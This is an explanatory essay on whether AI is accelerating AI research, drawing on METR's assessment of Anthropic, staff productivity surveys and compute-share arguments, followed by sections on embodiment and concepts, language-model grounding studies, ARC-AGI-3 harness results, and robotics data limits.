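The growth rate before the break hardly changes, because it is estimated from many models. The rate after the later break depends almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview, which came only two months after Opus 4.6, so small errors in the scores have large effects. If the score for Mythos Preview were three points too high, a rate measured over two months would be 18 points a year too high, while one measured over a full year would be only three points too high.

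The estimate of 4.3 was much too high for the models that followed, whereas METR's estimate of 1.9 held up when METR added half a year of new data. If Anthropic had kept gaining 67 points a year, its index would have risen by more than 30 points in just the six months after Mythos Preview. METR's ratio implies a rise of about 30 points over the whole year to October, assuming the earlier rate was about 15.5 points a year.

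The estimate depends just as much on the speed of earlier progress. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate would have been 20% higher, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also favours tasks that a computer or language model can grade. Progress on other kinds of work, which METR calls "messy", may not have sped up as much.

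The estimate could also be too low. METR's report, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. It also mentions evidence that the index has sometimes understated how much a new model's practical impact grew.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and state which of them depended on missing evidence. METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

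The missing evidence might not have settled the question anyway. METR found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Most, but not all, of METR's staff on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially valuable and could help other companies go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

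Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had an interest in how people saw its progress. But it isn't obvious which result would have helped it, because rapid progress attracts investors and also alarms regulators. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR has also criticised Anthropic's accounts of these risks. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR published a review of the August risk report on the same day as its main study. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

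### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR is confident that training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's compute kept growing, but no faster than before.

If compute contributed no more than before, the other sources of progress must have sped up by much more than the overall figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that growth in training compute and better software each supplied roughly half of earlier progress. Software would then have to contribute 2.8 times as much as before to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising for this reason. Mowshowitz adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So the result wasn't simply what these researchers had expected to find.

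METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with high uncertainty. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. A break in the trend in October 2025 therefore doesn't mean AI started to drive progress then.

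Ruling out compute leaves many other explanations, such as better training data, new ideas from researchers, or a larger staff. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done in the same year without AI. METR had internal evidence on the question, but outsiders can't check how it arrived at 80%.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In an earlier account of how it uses Claude, Anthropic explained that new employees receive specific tasks, more experienced ones receive a goal and choose the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. It found that Claude was strong at carrying out well-specified experiments but still had large gaps in the judgement needed to choose goals.

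These gaps may be narrowing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also say that recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

### Staff surveys and code counts

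Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than the company's overall progress would suggest. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output from using Mythos Preview. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had claimed for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

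METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence. Staff answered without much thought, and a company doesn't speed up by the same factor as its individual employees. The question is also hard to answer because people have to imagine doing their current work without tools they now use all day. Someone who uses AI to write 12 analyses in the time one used to take may feel 12 times as productive, even if only two affect any decision.

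Surveys outside Anthropic show smaller gains. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about their speed and the value of their work, and warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Cunningham and colleagues put the reported gains at 1.4-fold to twofold.

Controlled experiments avoid relying on people's impressions, but the choice of tasks can bias their results. An influential 2025 study by METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In a later version of the experiment, METR (2026) found that developers were selective about which tasks they included. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers leave out the tasks they would most hate to do without AI, the experiment misses some of the work where AI helps most and underestimates the benefit.

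In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate how much each researcher's total output had grown. The increase should be less than eightfold because writing code is only part of a researcher's job, but Kwa (2026) estimated that it was more than twofold under every standard economic model he tried. He stressed that others at METR disagree with him.

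His calculation assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025, and it calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If AI uses three lines where a person would have used one, the amount of code triples but the amount of work done stays the same.

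### From faster researchers to a faster company

Researchers need chips for experiments and often have to wait for results, so a company's progress depends on more than how fast they work. If AI makes researchers much faster but the supply of chips grows only at its usual rate, the company speeds up by less than its researchers do.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate the difference. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a small percentage gain in one input raises total research effort by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If we extend the rule to large gains, multiplying each person's productivity by *m* would multiply research effort by *m*^(1/3). The table applies this formula to the survey results.

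| Source of the estimate | Gain per person | Gain in total research effort |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | 1.1 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic staff on an internal model, October 2026 | 12 times | 2.3 times |

This helps explain how staff could feel 12 times as productive while the company moves only about twice as fast. But it also creates a problem for METR's estimate. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up and compute contributed no more than before, AI must have made software improve about 2.4 times as fast. If salaries are a third of spending, each researcher would have to be almost 15 times as productive, which is even more than the Slack polls suggest. If salaries are half of spending, each would have to be six times as productive.

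The formula is too simple to refute METR's estimate. AI can also make better use of compute, for instance by catching a faulty experiment before it runs, and Anthropic's actual budget shares aren't public. But the estimate can be right only if AI saves researchers a great deal of time or also helps in other ways.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

AI could double a company's pace of research without making it keep accelerating, because later models might help no more than current ones do. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up when staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. METR couldn't test for this at Anthropic because the company's compute grew throughout the study. Even full automation wouldn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, since improvements also get harder to find.

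The threshold from the previous section was a gain of about 15% in research effort for each additional ECI point. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported in March, each point added about 9%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Because the fourfold figure is probably too high, the true gain per point was probably below 9%.

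That calculation averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The later Slack polls offer a check. At the threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles every five points. If the internal model scored fewer than five points above Mythos 5, the doubling that staff reported would, taken at face value, put the loop above the threshold. But the gap was probably wider, because the polls were a few months apart and Anthropic has recently been gaining five points on its own index about every two months. The loop would then still be below the threshold, although perhaps not by much. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's index and Epoch's use different scales.

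Another way to estimate the gain is from the share of the research budget spent on running AI. In the model, a one-point rise in the ECI adds as much to AI's research output as running 15% to 30% more AI labour. The effect on total research effort also depends on the budget share, which would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share but think it is still low. The 15% to 30% range comes from older studies of different tasks, so the required share is uncertain too.

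In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that the company now values AI much more highly in its own research, but without the starting point it doesn't show how large the share has become. The share could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

METR's finding and the September analysis are therefore compatible, and Cunningham himself works at METR. AI can double the pace of research at a company that keeps buying chips and hiring people, even if research there would slow down once the buying and hiring stopped.

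### Will it continue?

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. AI may quickly run out of easy gains when it optimises algorithms by itself, and politics could slow the growth of compute. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The researchers think any self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities than in broad ones. AI could keep getting better at writing and optimising software while improving only slowly at less clearly defined work. METR's reliance on well-specified tasks therefore weakens its evidence about AI research less than it weakens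 any claim that machine intelligence as a whole is accelerating, because much AI research involves such tasks.

Some people expect the process to move much faster. Mowshowitz thinks AI could take over the whole cycle within a year, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to doing all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. These projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. But the remaining work includes choosing research goals, and Anthropic found Claude weak at that.

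The main sceptical evidence published since METR's study is the gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google, discussed earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* supports METR's own warning that benchmark progress may not extend to messy work. It doesn't contradict METR's estimate of Anthropic's benchmark progress, because it uses little or no data from Anthropic, which Naam says has published less detail than OpenAI. Anthropic could also have sped up partly by catching up with its competitors, in which case its growth would overstate the field's acceleration.

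McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The analysis would also compare the company's progress with the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic applies as its models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Researchers would need figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far kept private to find out whether the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much compute they use to train each model and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They also propose a randomised experiment to measure how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. If the gain per ECI point rose from one generation of models to the next, the loop would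 be getting stronger, even if it was still below the threshold.

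## Does intelligence need a body?

The AI models that now help to improve their successors have no bodies. They learned mainly from text and images, and they act mostly by producing more text. Whether their success counts against the idea that intelligence needs a body depends on what the body contributes. Philosophers and scientists have made four quite different claims about that:

- A learner needs a body to acquire concepts.
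- Symbols have meaning only for something that senses and acts.
- Only a creature with a body can have goals and tell what is relevant to them.
- A body is necessary only for acting in the physical world.

Someone could accept the last claim and reject all the others. The differences also matter for the growth of machine intelligence. If machines need bodies to form concepts, software without a body should soon stop improving, but if they need bodies only to handle physical things, software could get much better before the lack of a body held it back.

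### Arguments for the body

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the best-known argument that human concepts depend on human bodies. People often describe abstract things in physical terms: prices rise, spirits sink, and a friend is warm. Lakoff and Johnson argue that people understand abstract ideas largely through such metaphors, and that the metaphors come from bodily experience, such as watching a pile get taller as someone adds to it. They conclude that a creature with a very different body would think in different concepts. This is a plausible account of where the concepts came from, but it doesn't follow that every later learner has to repeat the experience, because a learner also encounters the metaphors in other people's speech.

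In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters. He assumes that symbols defined only by other symbols mean nothing to the system using them, and that a program which only manipulates symbols has only symbols of this kind. He concludes that for a system's symbols to mean anything to it, at least some must connect to the world through sensing and acting. Other symbols can then be defined in terms of these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

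In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued, more radically, that thinking is itself a kind of bodily activity. They began from the premise that a creature's body helps to determine the world it perceives. Pigeons, for example, have more kinds of colour receptor than people do, so their colours don't correspond to ours. The three also argued that meaning arises from a creature's dealings with its own world, rather than existing beforehand for symbols to label. If they were right, connecting a camera to a language model wouldn't give its words meaning, whereas on Harnad's view it might be a good start.

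Some people who think concepts need grounding tie it less closely to the body. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, a person's situation and regularities in the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity, also shape concepts. If so, a machine could have some grounding without anything like a human body.

The claim about goals and relevance comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty's argument that a skilled body responds to a situation directly, without first describing it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that any situation contains endless facts, and that which ones matter depends on what someone is doing. A program could use rules to select the relevant facts, but it would need more rules to decide when those rules applied, and so on without end. He thought people escape this regress because their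 needs and bodily skills already make some things stand out, as bread does to a hungry person. He concluded that a machine working from explicit facts, with no body and no needs, could not cope with ordinary life.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, but only a short time after that to produce human language and expert reasoning. He inferred that perception and movement are the hard part. He argued that AI researchers had skipped this part by giving their programs simplified descriptions of the world that people had prepared. He concluded that researchers should build complete robots that operate in real surroundings from the start, and add abilities in layers. His own robots reacted to their sensors without consulting a central model of the world.

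Brooks's advice was about the order in which to build intelligence. A machine that reasons well but can't walk would count against that advice, but not against his view that walking is hard. Dreyfus sympathised with the approach but later objected that robots built this way responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and didn't learn what mattered, so having a body wasn't enough to solve his problem either.

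### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, a concept is anything that plays the right part in thinking, just as a mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whatever its material. Functionalists reply to the embodiment arguments that people's writing reflects the structure of the world and of their experience, so a system that learns to predict the writing has to learn much of that structure. They conclude that if a model relates red correctly to orange, blood, embarrassment and traffic lights, and draws the right inferences from each, it has the concept of red, even though it has never seen anything.

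They disagree among themselves about how much the role includes. If having the concept of red includes being able to pick out a red object, a model that handles only text has at most part of the concept. But a camera and some training could supply the missing part, and neither is a body in the sense Varela or Dreyfus meant.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues more cautiously that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically rule out language models as models of the mind, because informed people still disagree about how much human meaning depends on grounding. The practical question is whether language models behave differently from people where grounding should matter most. If researchers can't measure any difference, they have little reason to say that grounding matters for the abilities in question.

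Defenders of embodiment can reasonably answer that people with bodies wrote the training data. People wrote that stoves are dangerous because some of them had been burned. On this view, language models learn indirectly from bodily experience, and their success shows only that the learner itself doesn't need a body.

Accepting this answer means giving up the claim that each learner needs a body, which is a large concession. But if the answer is right, models should be weakest where people write least about what they feel and do. Few people describe, for instance, how they shift their weight when stepping off a kerb.

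Harnad returned to the subject in *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with ChatGPT. He still thinks that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that they do well partly because human language, in very large quantities, has its own constraints that keep their output coherent.

### What people born blind know

Studies of people blind from birth can test whether understanding a concept requires the matching experience. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but could not understand colour. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the opposite. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups inferred that two bananas or two stop signs would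 probably share a colour, while two cars might not, and they gave similar explanations. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green.

Blind people seem to work out for themselves much of what they know about how animals look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour, the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind participants had memorised descriptions, they should have done best on colour. The researchers concluded that blind people infer an animal's appearance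 from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

Inference has limits, though. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* recounts that blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. It also describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, yet didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found that blind and sighted people shared a great deal of knowledge. They differed most clearly on animals, for which blind people listed fewer perceptual features.

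Brain scans give similar evidence. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared 21 people blind from birth with 22 sighted people as they thought about words for animals and for events such as sparkling. The brain areas that distinguish these categories responded similarly in both groups.

These studies are strong evidence against the idea that each concept needs its own kind of sensation, but much weaker evidence about minds with no senses at all. Blind participants can still feel objects with their hands, hear where things are, get tired and move around. They might understand colour partly by comparing it with texture or pitch, and a language model has no comparable sensory experience to start from.

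### How closely language models match human concepts

With language models, researchers can remove the other senses too. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 features, using the same instructions that earlier researchers had given to thousands of people. Seven features were general, such as how exciting or easy to imagine the thing is. Six concerned the senses, such as how far people experience the thing by smell, and five concerned movement of different parts of the body.

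People don't fully agree on such ratings, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features (out of 7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses (out of 6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
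| Movement (out of 5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second-hand account predicts these falling scores, since people write plenty about whether flowers are pleasant and little about which muscles they use to pick them. But GPT-4, which has no body, matched people on six bodily features.

Xu and colleagues attribute part of its success to training on images. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. The newer models improved most on features that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

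But images can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement on taste by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Yet models can learn very little about taste from images, and Gemini, which was also trained on them, still fell short by 5.03. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and much of its gain could have come from a better grasp of the same kind of text.

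Results also depend heavily on how researchers put the question. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers asked each model to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, social life and bodily experience. The models gave far more word associations than people did, and far fewer emotions or inner states. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, the best models reached 0.33 and people reached 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

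The gap nearly closed when the researchers asked the models directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, taste, emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better on this task. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it unless asked, rather like the blind participants who could name a fruit's colour but ignored it when sorting. The original gap may also exist partly because companies train chatbots to give informative answers, so a model asked about justice may produce something closer to an encyclopedia entry than to a first thought.

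A little training can bring out this knowledge. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) compared ratings of 1,572 words by people and by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, looking at which words each treated as similar. The correlation was only 0.192, but it rose to 0.724 after they trained the model further on human ratings from a set of 2,358 English words. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English correlation to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on movement, from 0.105 to 0.345. Training with the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format helped much less.

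Both sides can cite this result. The extra training consisted of reports by people with bodies, so it was purely secondhand bodily experience. But a few thousand ratings couldn't have taught the model about words they didn't cover, in another language, unless it already had most of the necessary information and was using it badly.

None of these experiments cleanly separates language from bodily experience. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory information language already carries. If it carries a lot, a model trained on text can draw on other people's sensory experience, even without senses of its own. Ratings also test only what a system can report, so a model could rate "kick" correctly for leg movement and still be unable to control a leg.

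### Learning by acting

Text and pictures do not let a learner try something and see what happens. The classic evidence that this matters comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs into a lit drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements drove a small basket that held the other kitten and kept it from walking. Both saw much the same moving scene, but only the walking kitten controlled it.

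After about 30 hours on average, the active kittens put out their paws when someone carried them towards a table. They also avoided glass over an apparent drop. Their passive partners didn't put out their paws, and stepped onto the glass over the deep side about as readily as over the shallow side. After two days of moving freely in the light, the passive kittens behaved normally.

Varela, Thompson and Rosch took the kitten experiment as support for their view that perceiving is something a creature does. The experiment involved only ten pairs, and the passive kittens might have stopped paying attention because looking never made any difference. It also tested movement guided by sight, not concepts or reasoning. Most importantly, the passive kittens had bodies but lacked a connection between their own movements and what they saw. Software can have that connection if its actions change the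 input it receives next.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third in a series of reasoning tests that Chollet began. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim by trying things. The games use no language and require only basic notions such as objects and space. After each action, a model receives a text version of the next screen. Its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with human players.

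The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, but that doesn't mean every person solves every game. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the surrounding software that controls which tools it can use and what information it retains between requests. The table shows how much difference this made in 2026. The launch score comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The other scores come from ARC Prize: *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* for GPT-5.5, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for GPT-6 Astra.

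| Model | Test setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch in March | Official | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Official | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness: keeps only the notes it chooses to write | Semi-private | 62.7% |
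| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter: keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories | Semi-private | 99.9% |

ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The gap between Astra's two scores is more informative about embodiment. The same model earned both scores without a body, and it was held back in the standard setup mainly by how little of its own earlier thinking it could keep. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* similarly reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% officially. Strands Agents is advertising its product, so its claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's own tests.

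Astra also learned from less experience than people did. With the Provider Adapter and the most reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. But that run cost about $17,300, enough to pay human testers for more than 1,300 game attempts at about $13 each, before bonuses.

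Astra did well by building an explicit model and planning with it, whereas Brooks wanted machines to do without internal models and use the world itself. Astra wrote itself compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In one game, a note gave the turn, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying.

That approach suits these games unusually well because the same action always has the same result and nothing moves while the player thinks. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed aims and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Astra had also learned from human text before it played. The scores therefore show that a system trained on human text can learn the rules of a small artificial world without a physical body. They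 don't show whether it could have learned the concepts it started with through interaction alone. Testing that would require a system that had never learned from human writing.

### Which claims have language models weakened?

Progress in AI has weakened Dreyfus's claim about relevance more than his other claims. In 2012, the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge to test whether machines can judge what is relevant. In a typical question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine has to work out what "it" refers to. Grammar doesn't help, so the machine has to recognize that the relative sizes matter. By 2019, a language model could answer about 90% of the questions correctly. Some of that success may have come from accidental clues in the wording, but models now handle long and loosely worded requests that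 no program of the 1970s could have handled.

Dreyfus could fairly reply that he was criticising programs made of explicit facts and rules, and that those programs did fail. That criticism looks better than it did in 1972, since neural networks succeeded partly because nobody tried to write the rules down. But the networks learned what tends to matter from examples, without bodily needs such as hunger, which makes his view that relevance requires a body look weaker.

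Whether a machine has goals is harder to judge. Astra did more than follow an order, since it worked out the aim of each game for itself. But it played because people had set it a task, and losing did it no harm, whereas an animal that misjudges its surroundings may starve. Some philosophers think that only something with a life to lose can really have goals, a view that is tied to the question of whether machines could be conscious. This may matter little for predicting what machines will do, because a system that reliably pursues an aim it got from training or a prompt can have the same effects as one that cares about the outcome.

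Language models are good evidence that an individual learner can acquire most concepts without a body, at least if the test is whether it makes the same judgements as people. But every leading model has learned from what people wrote, so these models are no evidence that concepts could have first arisen without bodies. Models have done worst with movement, which is also what written language conveys least well.

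Behavioural tests can do little to refute the claim that symbols have no meaning without sensing and acting. Even if a model matched human ratings perfectly, Varela and his co-authors could still say that the words meant something only to the people who read them. But a claim defended this way no longer predicts that a machine will fail at anything, so it could be true even if machine abilities kept growing just as fast.

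Language models provide little evidence against the modest claim that acting in the physical world requires some kind of body. This claim is also the most clearly relevant to whether machine intelligence keeps growing faster, because some research has to wait for physical experiments.

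## Is progress in robots keeping pace with progress in software?

AI systems are far worse at handling objects than at writing programs. Robots are improving, partly because engineers now build their control software from the same kind of model that chatbots use. In driving, the best available comparison suggests slower progress than in software. Nobody has a good enough series of measurements to make that comparison for robot hands. A lag in robotics would slow the growth of machine intelligence only if machines had to run laboratories, factories and building sites to keep improving.

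### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. For a chess-playing robot, for example, choosing the move is easier than picking up the piece.

Like Brooks, Moravec appealed to evolution. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, a tiny fraction of the time that animals have been sensing and moving. Evolution has made people so good at seeing and walking that they don't notice how hard these tasks are, while reasoning feels hard because human brains are still bad at it.

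Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, finds this explanation incomplete, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He argues that evolution greatly refines only skills that are both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction. He also points out that the human genome has about 3 billion letters, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections, more than 30,000 for each letter. The genome therefore can't store finished skills, so evolution must have produced a brain that learns them efficiently. Robots lack an equally efficient way to learn.

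Erdil suggests a rough way to predict which skills AI will master first. If the best people at a skill greatly outperform average people with the same training, evolution has probably done little to refine that skill, so machines should master it earlier. By this test, AI should master mathematical research before plumbing.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replies in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind. They concentrate on tasks that are easy for only one of the two, so whatever is easy for people seems to be hard for computers, and vice versa. Narayanan adds that computers reason easily only in closed settings with fixed rules, like chess. Computer vision was a standard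 example of a hard problem until a breakthrough around 2012, and he warns that robotics could change just as suddenly.

His objection undermines the paradox as a general law, but robots could still lag behind software for more specific reasons. One likely reason is a shortage of data.

### How robots learn to move

The leading robot models are vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the towel". A network already trained on images and text interprets them, and another part of the model turns the result into movement commands. For one common research arm, each command consists of eight numbers, seven for the joints and one for the gripper. The robot moves, the cameras record the new scene, and the cycle repeats.

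Mistakes can build up in this cycle. If the robot pushes a cup aside while reaching for it, the next command must be based on a scene that may not resemble anything in the training data.

Developers need recordings that pair video with the robot's motor commands to train the part that controls movement. The internet has plenty of text and pictures but almost no such recordings, so companies usually make them by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the same task again and again.

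Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The order of magnitude is plausible, since reading ten trillion words at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take 76,000 years. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had produced in less than a year. He calculates that at that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years.

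The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rate stays the same.

| Rate of collection | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 100,000 years |
| 5.5 years of data per year | 18,000 years |
| One year of data in the first year, doubling every year | 17 years |
| 100,000 robots recording day and night | 1 year |

It isn't clear that robots need so much data, either. People learn to use their hands well in less than 20 years, so the 100,000-year figure reflects how inefficiently current models learn. Models can also learn from data recorded on other robots. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from other robots and the web, plus only about 400 hours of data from the mobile robots it was testing. In tests on familiar kinds of objects, the model followed instructions 86% of the time, compared with 66% when it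 was trained without the recordings from stationary robots in other homes. Leaving out the web data made no difference in this test.

### Simulation, video and working fleets

Simulated practice is cheap and works well for robots that fly or walk. Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects, because a grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

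Simulation is more useful for comparing models. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four robot models in simulation in the same order as RoboArena, which tests real robots. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 24. *MESA* (2026) also found broad agreement between simulated and real rankings, but only after the models were trained further on simulated data. Models trained on real robots succeeded too rarely in the simulation to be ranked.

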